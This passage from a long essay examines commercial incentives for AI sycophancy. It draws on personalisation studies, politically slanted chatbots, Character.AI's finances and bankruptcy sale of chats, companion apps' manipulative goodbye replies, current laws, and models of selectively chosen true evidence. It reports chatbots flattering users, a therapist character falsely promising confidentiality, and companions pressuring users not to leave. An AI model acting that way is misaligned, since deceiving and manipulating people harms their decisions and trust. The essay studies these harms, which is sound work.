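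The result again depends on users being able to tell good advice from bad. If they reward reassurance instead, a company can use personalisation to reassure people with opposite beliefs, whereas a slanted newspaper has to pick an audience. In the earlier example, two competing newspapers slanted their reports beyond what even their most committed readers wanted. An assistant could give each reader exactly the slant they prefer. This would be less extreme for some readers, but none would get a report that suited someone else.

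Private answers are also harder to check. When Fox reported false claims about Dominion, rivals, viewers and eventually a court could examine the same broadcasts. Two people who get different answers from an assistant may never compare them. *AI Pandering* (2026) compared such answers by having AI-simulated users with different political views talk to ChatGPT and Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. Their stated confidence in the same facts also varied with the user's apparent politics. Differences in tone can be harmless, but the evidence for a fact does not depend on who is asking, so at least some users got a misleading impression of how strong that evidence was.

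### What memory does to agreement

An assistant needs to know something about its users to treat them differently. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models either the students' conversations or short memory profiles drawn from them. They asked each model about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that that person had done anything wrong.

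| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain part of their large effect. Some of the effect of the conversations has nothing to do with the user, since unrelated artificial conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini. Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content, according to Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*.

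The students also rated explanations of political issues by two of the models. The explanations moved closer to the students' views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, when the model had correctly worked out what those views were. Access to the students' conversations did not by itself have this effect.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models with invented user profiles covering traits such as age, education and personality. The profiles generally made answers more emotionally validating, but their effect on agreement depended on the task. When users asked for personal advice, models with a profile were more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. When models judged who was to blame in a situation, the profiles didn't affect whether they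 held the user responsible. In debates, the profiles made models more open to the user's position, and one model, tested over ten rounds, abandoned its position more often when its opponent's arguments drew on personal experience. The profiles had no systematic effect on factual questions.

The two studies' findings partly conflict on what is to blame, possibly because Kelley and Riedl gave models no instructions on how to use the profiles, whereas Jain and colleagues told them to personalise. If that explains the difference, a company could keep the benefits of memory by changing how it tells the model to use it. Knowing more about a user can help an assistant find flaws in her plan as well as flatter her.

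### Choosing an assistant that shares one's politics

Some companies sell political agreement openly. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes Gab AI and Truth Search as alternatives built by conservative social media companies. *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America’s Political and Cultural Wars* (2025), a note on a *New York Times* article, adds Enoch and Gab's Arya, both made for right-wing users. There seems to be no reliable public count of these products' users, so their existence is weak evidence of how large demand is.

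Assistants marketed for their politics don't always deliver what they advertise. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a *Washington Post* test that included Arya, which Gab says was "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Customers who buy an assistant for its politics may be relying more on its brand than on its answers.

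Grok may lean further right when users say they are conservative. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants with scripted users who differed only in their stated politics. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused to take a position with most users, and engaged more with conservatives without accommodating them. A company trying only to please each user would have no obvious reason to treat the two sides so differently, so training data and the company's own aims probably matter too.

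People sort themselves politically when they can choose an AI system. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four systems and later chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap was 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in a later one that paid people for accuracy.

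Participants were paid for accuracy, which should have discouraged them from knowingly choosing comfort instead. Many may have thought the assistant that matched their politics was more reliable, as some readers do with newspapers. The experiment therefore shows demand for like-minded assistants more clearly than demand for comforting falsehoods.

Such sorting could make assistants' answers diverge if companies train them on their own users' feedback. Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of each of three models on simulated feedback, 90 per cent of it from Democrats for one copy and 90 per cent from Republicans for the other. The copies then disagreed on 12 to 41 per cent of new survey questions on which the parties differ. In a smaller test, training both copies on feedback from the general population reduced disagreement from 32 to 4 per cent. Today's audiences are not known to be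 nearly as one-sided as those in the simulation, and nobody tested whether users would notice the differences. Because the questions asked for opinions, a model that moved towards its audience's views did not necessarily become less accurate.

### When competition should help

Competition should favour accuracy where customers learn the outcome and can connect it to the advice. A buyer discovers what a watch case is made of when the watch arrives, and may avoid that seller next time. Political claims and accounts of old quarrels rarely produce such clear results, so an honest rival has little evidence to show customers that its answers are more accurate.

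If leaving is easy, customers can abandon an assistant that misled them, but also one that told them something unwelcome. Leaving becomes harder as an assistant builds up memories of the user, because a new one has to start from the beginning. Suppose a candid assistant loses 4 customers in 100 in the first week, while a flattering one misleads 10 in 100, who find out a year later. If leaving is still easy by then, all 10 go and the candid assistant keeps more customers. If 7 of them stay because of the year of stored memories, only 3 go and the flattering assistant keeps more. In the experiment that Törnberg and colleagues describe, 71 per cent returned to a model they had preferred before, although that may be because they liked it.

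A reputation for accuracy is more valuable when outsiders can compare answers. Assistant users don't all see the same report, as newspaper readers do, but researchers can partly make up for this by sending the same question as different kinds of user. Publishing the results helps only if customers care about them. A user who judges an assistant by whether it agrees with her may trust it less after an accurate answer she disagrees with, as readers do in the reputation model of the news.

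Business buyers come closest to the user the hopeful theory assumes, because they can test several assistants on past cases with known answers before signing a contract. But they may want a slant of their own. Brookings describes a US executive order that limits federal purchases to "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral models, but notes that it defines bias broadly enough to include concepts such as systemic racism. A business may also buy an assistant to persuade other people. A retailer has good reason to reject a model that flatters its staff, but much less to reject one that falsely tells customers a watch case is silicone, unless returns, lawsuits or lost repeat sales make the lie expensive.

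## Companion chatbots: selling comfort, and the laws that followed

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character and keeps up the relationship over many conversations. Its users mostly want company rather than advice, so companion apps are the closest thing to a market for comfort. A subscription to a general assistant also pays for practical help, which makes it hard to tell how much of the money is spent on comfort. Character.AI has the best-documented finances of any companion company because it had to describe them to a court when it went bankrupt in October 2026.

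### Two hours a day, 44 cents a month

Former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Two years later, investors put in $150 million at a $1 billion valuation (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026). Most people used the app for free, while a $9.99 monthly subscription added features such as voice calls with the characters. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported 20 million monthly users in February 2025 and, a few months later, revenue of about $30 million a year.

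The later figures come from a sworn declaration by Character.ai's chief executive, Colin Adams, as reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). The app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users averaged about 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising.

That is 44 cents per monthly user. If every subscriber paid the full monthly price, only about 280,000 people, or 2.3 per cent of users, subscribed.

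Users may still have valued the characters' companionship highly. Two hours a day is a lot of time to give up, and they could have the conversations without paying. The subscription price shows only what some of them would pay for voice calls and other extras. Character.AI would have had to charge for the conversations to learn what the companionship was worth to users.

It is also unclear how much of this comfort rested on false beliefs. Someone who talks to a fictional detective, knowing he is fictional, is no more deceived than the reader of a novel. Like the sophisticated user with the market stall, she isn't fooled, but she still gets what she came for, because enjoying a story doesn't depend on believing it. Other characters presented themselves as something they were not. When two consumer groups tested a chatbot that posed as a therapist, it promised that "Anything you share here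 stays just between you and me", according to a court filing cited in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). The company kept users' chats, which later became part of a bankruptcy sale.

That promise was both comforting and false, and it could lead people to reveal more than they otherwise would. But the testers weren't ordinary customers, and a single exchange can't show how many users believed such promises or subscribed because of them.

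### Weak revenue and legal trouble

Character.AI's legal trouble began with harm to children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the company's chatbot characters, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). His family sued, and others followed. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, partly because of questions from regulators. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits. The same month, Kentucky became the first state to sue a company over harm from a chatbot, according to *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

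The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", which doesn't show how much each mattered. The company's accounts allow a rough separation. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays that the company spent 56.1 million dollars on computing and 19.7 million on salaries and benefits from January to August. The table shows these totals as monthly averages.

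| Monthly amount, 2026 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions (August) | 2.8 |
| Advertising (August) | 2.5 |
| Computing (average) | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits (average) | 2.5 |
| Operating loss (August) | 8–9 |

Computing alone cost more than the app brought in. The company lost 8 to 9 million dollars a month on revenue of 5.3 million, so it must have spent around 14 million a month. After computing and staff, that leaves between 4 and 5 million for marketing, lawyers and other bills. Even if all of that had gone to legal costs, the company would still have lost about 4 million dollars a month without them. Koebler likewise reports that the company called its legal costs a contributing cause but described a business that was unsustainable even without them.

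Heavy use was part of the problem, because a subscriber who talked for an extra hour added to the computing cost without adding to the revenue. The company had greatly reduced its computing bill from $13.8 million a month in 2024 by switching to cheaper hardware and adapting freely available models, but the app still spent about $1.30 on computing for every dollar it earned.

According to Rijo, lawsuits and regulators scared away investors, whom the company needed because it was losing money every month. This seems to have hurt the company more than losing younger users did. Monthly revenue in mid-2025 was about 2.5 million dollars, most of it from subscriptions. A year later, after the ban, subscriptions alone brought in 2.8 million a month. Minors were therefore probably not the main source of subscription income, although the company had also increased its marketing in the meantime.

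Talkie, a similar app from the Chinese company MiniMax, had no better revenue. MiniMax reported in its listing prospectus that Talkie and its Chinese version earned about 19 million dollars in the first nine months of 2025, or 2.1 million a month. MiniMax was also losing far more than it earned overall. But it had a video generator and other products to show investors, and it raised about 600 million dollars by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The two apps differed in their access to capital, and selling comfort was not visibly a better business for Talkie, which survived.

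The sector is still growing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps earned 150 million dollars from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. Character.AI never earned more than about 5.3 million dollars a month, so it accounted for at most about a tenth of that total. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what people will pay for companionship in general, and better evidence that a company can hold someone's attention for two hours a day without earning enough to cover the cost.

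### An auction of private conversations

Character.AI's most valuable assets included its characters, its models and its users' chats. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than 50 million dollars. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, Disney offered 20 million dollars for a licence to some of the technology and had already hired 66 of the 86 staff. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company, bid for the app. The judge made Character.AI disclose that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bidder.

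In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the planned auction. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the data for sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with internet addresses and the risk scores that the company had given some users. The chats included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and physicians. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it didn't sell personal information for money. The proposed terms would not have required the buyer to honour requests to delete the chats.

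Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth over 32 million dollars, according to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included 24.7 million dollars in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that adults' chats would move with the app so that people could keep using it, and that the sale excluded the accounts and data of anyone under 18. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

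At August's rate, the app was earning about $64 million a year, so the winning bid was roughly half a year's revenue. In 2025, a valuation of $1 billion would have been 33 times the app's revenue then. Part of the fall must reflect the ongoing losses and legal risk that a buyer would take on, so the price doesn't measure how much users valued the comfort.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

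Companion apps can also hold people's attention by making it unpleasant to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had a GPT model play the user on six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and Replika. After four exchanges, the model sent an ordinary farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people sorted them by hand.

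They found six tactics. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something she would miss, or implied that the chatbot would suffer without her. Others pressed her with questions, ignored her goodbye, or had the character hold on to her as if she needed its permission to go. Five of the six apps used at least one of these tactics, in 37 per cent of their replies on average. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 per cent for Talkie and 26.5 per cent for Character.AI. Flourish, an app for mental well-being, never used them. That makes it hard to blame the technology alone, although Flourish was built for a different purpose.

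The simulated user had sent only a few messages, so the appeals can't have been a response to a long attachment. The audit doesn't establish whether anyone designed the replies or the models learned them from fiction, romantic role-play or users' reactions.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, who chatted with a companion chatbot and received either a manipulative or a neutral reply when they said goodbye. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People normally do very little after saying goodbye, so even this increase may amount to only a short exchange. Hints that the user would miss something had the strongest effect. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

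In the final experiment, participants who read replies using the same tactics felt more manipulated, were more likely to say they would leave the app and speak badly of it, and thought the company faced a greater risk of legal action. Needy and controlling replies provoked the strongest negative reactions. The experiment measured intentions and did not track whether participants cancelled.

Longer conversations and lost renewals have opposite effects on a company's revenue, and a short trial shows only the first. At $9.99 a month and a monthly renewal rate of 90 per cent, a subscriber brings in about $100 on average before cancelling. If the farewells lowered the rate to 89 per cent, that would fall to about $91. The extra minutes of conversation would have to earn $9 per subscriber to make up the difference, which is probably more than extra advertisements would bring in.

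These replies often contained falsehoods, such as a chatbot's claim to be lonely without its user, which she had no good reason to believe. They worked by making users uneasy rather than comforting them, and users seem to have disliked them. A rule against pestering people when they try to end a chat would therefore not cover pleasant falsehoods, which users have much less reason to complain about.

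### What the present rules reach

One test of the rules is the case of an adult who pays for a general assistant and asks it whether to rent a market stall. The assistant tells her that her weak plan is sound. She knows she is talking to a machine, is in no danger of hurting herself, and enjoys the answer.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would it reach her case? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | No |
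| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | No |
| State attorneys general's letter | Sent in December 2025, not binding | It covers the behaviour but can't compel a change |
| Federal Trade Commission's inquiry | Opened in September 2025 to gather facts | No, though the agency's general powers might |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Perhaps, if the service offers emotional companionship |
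| EU ban on manipulative AI | Applies since February 2025 | Only if the harm is significant |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Planned, not yet law | It depends on the text |

California's law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but a general assistant with a memory and a warm manner could well fall within the definition. The duties are narrow. The company must tell people that they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. For users it knows to be minors, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours and guard against sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000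 per violation.

An assistant can meet every one of these duties and still praise the stall. An earlier draft of SB 243 came closer to addressing the commercial motive. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving out rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does. Legislators removed that part before the bill passed.

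New York's law protects adults as well as children. A company must remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a person. It must also direct users who mention suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. The law defines a companion partly by whether it asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency. Much of a general assistant's work is of those kinds. Even where the law applies, the reminder doesn't address the mistake of the woman with the stall, who knows that the adviser is a machine but trusts its verdict.

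In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen companies about what they called "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Their letter is closer to her case than anything else in the table. They asked companies to test models for these outputs before release, allow outside audits, and keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. The last request addresses the problem with GPT-4o, where good results with users had outweighed testers' doubts. However, the Illinois Attorney General's summary of the letter stresses the danger to children and vulnerable people, and the letter creates no new duty. It relies on the threat that the states will sue under existing consumer laws.

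In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The agency asked how they test for harm, especially to children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement. It could learn from the answers whether the companies know that people return to chatbots that agree with them, which hardly anyone outside the companies can measure. But the inquiry is a study, and it changes nothing for users until the agency acts on it.

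China has gone further in regulating how companies build such products. Draft rules its internet regulator published in December 2025 apply to services that imitate a human personality and engage with people emotionally. They bar emotional manipulation, false promises that seriously affect what users do, and misleading information that leads them into unreasonable decisions. Companies must remind users to pause after two hours and may not make dependence a design goal. They also may not obstruct anyone who wants to leave, which is the kind of behaviour De Freitas and colleagues found. The ban on misleading people into unreasonable decisions covers adults as well as minors, and would fit the market stall example. But an assistant that simply answers a business question is probably not offering an emotional relationship, so the rules may not apply to it.

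The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques for adults too, and a company that uses them can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. False praise could meet the first two conditions, since the user rents the stall only because of it, but her average loss of 50 dollars is almost certainly too small to count as significant harm. Someone who gave up a job or stopped a medical treatment would have a much better case, if she could show that the assistant's flattery was a deceptive technique and not an honest error.

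The European Commission has planned the Digital Fairness Act to address gaps in consumer law, including those around designs that trick or hook people and personalisation that exploits their weaknesses. An assistant that learned which users respond to praise, and praised them more, would raise the concern about personalisation. Any proposal will need approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments, so it is too early to say whether the final law would cover an assistant's agreement with its users or only features like endless scrolling and hard-to-cancel subscriptions.

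Older, more general laws may reach further than the new ones. American and European consumer law both forbid companies to mislead customers in ways that affect what they buy. This applies most clearly when a false claim leads to a sale, as Florida alleges in the case of Allan Brooks, who upgraded his subscription to work on an imaginary discovery. A company that advertised candid advice while knowingly training its assistant to flatter would also be exposed. The ordinary case is less clear, because nobody promised candour and the user paid for access to the assistant before it told her anything about the stall. The attorneys general argue that Character.AI's service itself appears to violate such laws, but the families' settlements and the bankruptcy have given courts few chances to decide how far that argument goes.

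### The case for going further

Advocates of stricter rules can start with the harm the user suffers later. The woman with the stall enjoys a few days of confidence, then loses money on a plan she would have dropped. Adults are generally free to trade future money for present pleasure, as they do when they buy an expensive holiday, but she didn't know she was making that trade. Even counting the comfort, it can leave her worse off than hearing the truth would have.

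This argument depends on how much she values the comfort, which no regulator can observe and which differs from person to person. It is therefore strongest where the loss is so large that few people would accept it in exchange for a good mood, as with medical advice or life savings. The argument can also rest on consent instead of on whether she was better off overall. On that view, the assistant denied her the right to choose between comfort and advice, even if she ended up happier.

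Harm to other people doesn't depend on what she would have chosen. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who were told they were right in a quarrel were less willing to apologise or make amends. Part of the harm then falls on a sister or friend who never subscribed to the service. Political falsehoods spread the harm even more widely. Economists usually regard harm to outsiders as a better reason for regulation than harm to oneself, but it is also harder to prove. Nobody has yet traced a lost friendship or an election result to the difference between an ordinary assistant and a less agreeable one.

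A third argument compares assistants with professionals. A doctor may not falsely tell a patient that a tumour is harmless to please her and bring her back. Investment advisers in the United States must serve their clients' interests and disclose their conflicts of interest. These rules exist because clients can't easily check the advice and advisers might profit from giving bad advice. Both are also true of an assistant that answers medical or financial questions and whose maker depends on subscription renewals.

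Such a duty could forbid falsehoods without forcing unwelcome facts on anyone. A doctor respects a patient's decision to decline a test for Huntington's disease, but may not falsely tell her that she tested negative. Similarly, an assistant could leave out an assessment when the user asked only for help with a budget, but would have to give an honest one if she asked. This would allow the kind of silence that many people seem to want.

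The comparison gets weaker the further the subject is from a recognised profession. Doctors can lose their licence, work in a defined field, and have colleagues who can testify about what a competent doctor would have said. An assistant may give opinions on blood pressure, wedding speeches and old quarrels in the same conversation, and no standard of competent practice covers telling someone that her novel is good. A duty confined to medicine, law and finance would be workable, but it would not cover most of the flattery in the experiments.

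### The case against

In the United States, any rule about what an assistant may tell an adult will face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which covers some false statements. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military honours. It distinguished such lies from fraud, in which someone lies to obtain money or another benefit. A flattering assistant falls between the two, because its maker earns money from subscriptions but seldom from a particular lie. In 2018 the court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection, which makes the comparison with doctors less useful to legislators.

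Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage of the Setzer family's case, that they did, and the case settled before a higher court could consider the question. The industry prefers to set its own limits. Kathleen Farley of the trade association Chamber of Progress, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, compared Character.AI's age checks with the ratings that film and game companies apply voluntarily, and said the First Amendment leaves such choices to private actors. The comparison suits age limits better than flattery, because a parent can see a film's rating before a child watches it, but no label warns a chatbot user that a flattering verdict is unreliable.

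To enforce a rule against comforting falsehoods, someone also has to decide what is false. A court could do this for the claims about Dominion with two years and thousands of documents, but nobody can do it for millions of private conversations a day, most of them about matters with no established answer. Governments may also use this power for their own ends. China's draft rules combine the ban on misleading users with a requirement that training data reflect "core socialist values". In the United States, President Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission in December 2025 to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that would make AI models change truthful answers. Federal and state officials may therefore disagree about which of them is protecting the truth.

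Regulators can avoid much of this problem by judging the company's conduct instead of each answer. They could require the company to test how often its assistant abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and to publish the results. This would not require regulators to judge the quality of anyone's novel. The attorneys general's request for testing and audits takes this approach. Such tests would work best on questions with known answers, and a company might learn to do well on those while its assistant kept flattering users about everything else.

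The remaining objection is that adults are entitled to comfort. Many users of companion apps are lonely, and in experiments by De Freitas and several co-authors, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least briefly. Someone who asks a chatbot to play an admiring friend, and understands what she has asked for, harms nobody by enjoying it. A law that made every assistant correct its users would take that enjoyment from her to protect people who had misunderstood what they were getting.

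This objection is strong against a ban on comfort but much weaker against rules about how companies supply it. It depends on users knowing what they are choosing, and in the experiments on personal advice, most people did not notice that the assistant would have taken their side whatever they said. It also does not justify a company concealing what it knows. If OpenAI or a rival had trial results showing that people came back more often to a version that misled them, it could publish those results without taking comfort away from anyone who still wanted it.

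## Redesigning assistants: which changes weaken the pull

A company that wants its assistant to flatter people less must first find out when it flatters them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April 2026. Counting each user once left about 639,000 conversations. In roughly 38,000 of those, people asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or what to do about a partner.

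To protect users' privacy, the researchers had another Claude model grade these conversations. The grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were common enough to make up about a third of the sycophantic ones.

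In one common pattern, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. That may well have been true, so the 25 per cent measures unsupported agreement, which is sometimes correct. Staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand, and the Claude model that did the grading may miss the same faults as the Claude models it grades.

Anthropic found that users argued with Claude in 21 per cent of conversations about relationships, against an average of 15 per cent on other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where users argued and 9 per cent of those where they didn't. But the extra arguments explain little of the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. Six more arguments per 100 conversations, each raising the chance of sycophancy by 9 percentage points, would raise that rate by only about half a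 point. The one-sided stories people tell about their relationships probably matter more.

Anthropic then created artificial conversations in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. The model in training wrote two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, rather than on whether a user would have enjoyed them.

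To check the result, the researchers took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and made the new models continue them as if the earlier answers were their own. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused this, since much else had changed between the models. The result applies only to these difficult conversations, so the ordinary rate of 25 per cent may not have halved.

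The study is good evidence that a company can reduce sycophancy if it decides to, but Anthropic did not report whether users liked the new answers less or came back less often.

### Why true examples can mislead

An assistant can mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them, so a ban on false statements would not be enough, though it sounds simpler than measuring sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths show how selective truths can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

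For example, a user sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and a 30 per cent chance that it is "any even numbers". The second rule is the real one. She tells a chatbot her first guess, and it gives her another example, 8, 10, 12. The chatbot picked this example to match her guess and would have done so whichever rule was true, so she has learned nothing. But if she assumes the example came from the real rule, and "any even numbers" would produce such a sequence only one time in ten, she will become 96 per cent sure of her guess. An unbiased chatbot would take its examples from the real rule, and nine times in ten it would show her a sequence that ruled her guess out.

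Batista and Griffiths prove that such users make no progress on average. If people guess each rule with a probability equal to their belief in it, and the chatbot draws its example d₁ from the guessed rule, the average of p(h | d₀, d₁) equals p(h | d₀), where h is a possible rule and d₀ is the original evidence. Of 100 users like the one above, 70 guess the narrow rule and become surer of it. Of the other 30 users, 27 see an example that makes them certain of the broad rule, and three see one that misleads them. Average belief in the narrow rule is still 70 per cent, although nearly everyone is now more confident.

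They tested the idea on 557 people, who had three rounds to find the rule "all three numbers must be even". In each round, participants saw a sequence, stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had different instructions for each group.

| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random sequences that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
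| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave sequences that matched the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chose for itself (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. People shown random examples found the rule five times as often, though seven in ten still missed it. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking but chose its own examples, and 11.8 per cent found the rule. Adding praise to the ordinary behaviour therefore did no visible harm, which suggests that the choice of examples caused the poor results.

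Random sequences were the most useful examples but also the most discouraging. Among people who saw them, 16 per cent never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Some of them may have given up, and a company would notice if its customers did the same. But the puzzle took about five minutes and participants had nothing at stake. People might tolerate more doubt about something that mattered to them.

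### A chatbot limited to facts and a user who has been warned

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations about a yes-or-no question. In each of 100 rounds, the user gives one of the two answers as her opinion, choosing each with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. In some of its replies it says whatever best supports the opinion she has just given, and in the rest it reports a piece of evidence at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each share of sycophantic replies and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer.

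Users who trusted a chatbot that could invent evidence became certain of something false half the time if it always agreed with them, and almost never if it was impartial. Limiting the chatbot to true evidence made this less common. But false certainty still increased with sycophancy, detectably so even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

The same numbers apply to the market stall. Suppose the plan is unsound and 40 per cent of reports from similar stalls are good. The chatbot always picks the more agreeable of two true reports. If the user says she thinks the plan is sound, she hears a good report unless both are bad, so 64 per cent of the time. If she says she doubts it, she hears a good report only when both are good, or 16 per cent of the time. When she is equally likely to say either, the average is 40 per cent, as with an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71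 per cent confident, most of the reports she hears are good, and her confidence tends to keep rising.

If she thinks the chatbot picks its reports at random, each good one multiplies her odds by 1.5 and each bad one divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she passes the tipping point when she has seen three more good reports than bad. When she has seen twelve more good than bad, she is 99 per cent sure of a plan that will lose money, even though every report was true.

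Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and works out from the conversation how sycophantic this one is. She was much less likely to become certain of something false, but her risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. Above 50 per cent, the flattery became so obvious that she learned to discount it. Combining a warned user with a chatbot limited to facts did not remove the risk either. She was worse off with that chatbot than with one that invented facts, probably because it is harder to detect that facts have been selected than that they have been made up.

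However, the warned user's remaining risk is small. By a standard result in probability, someone who starts at even odds and knows how sycophantic chatbots tend to be will become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, on average. That is still a lot of people if hundreds of millions use an assistant, but a warning would work well for anyone who reasoned this well.

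People who notice a chatbot's flattery often don't become sceptical. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some did, while others accepted the flattery or even liked it. Allan Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but carried on.

The users in both models want only the truth, so sycophancy can produce false confidence even without demand for comforting falsehoods. A rule about facts or a warning label doesn't change the company's training rewards, which lead the assistant to agree.

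### Ratings collected after the outcome

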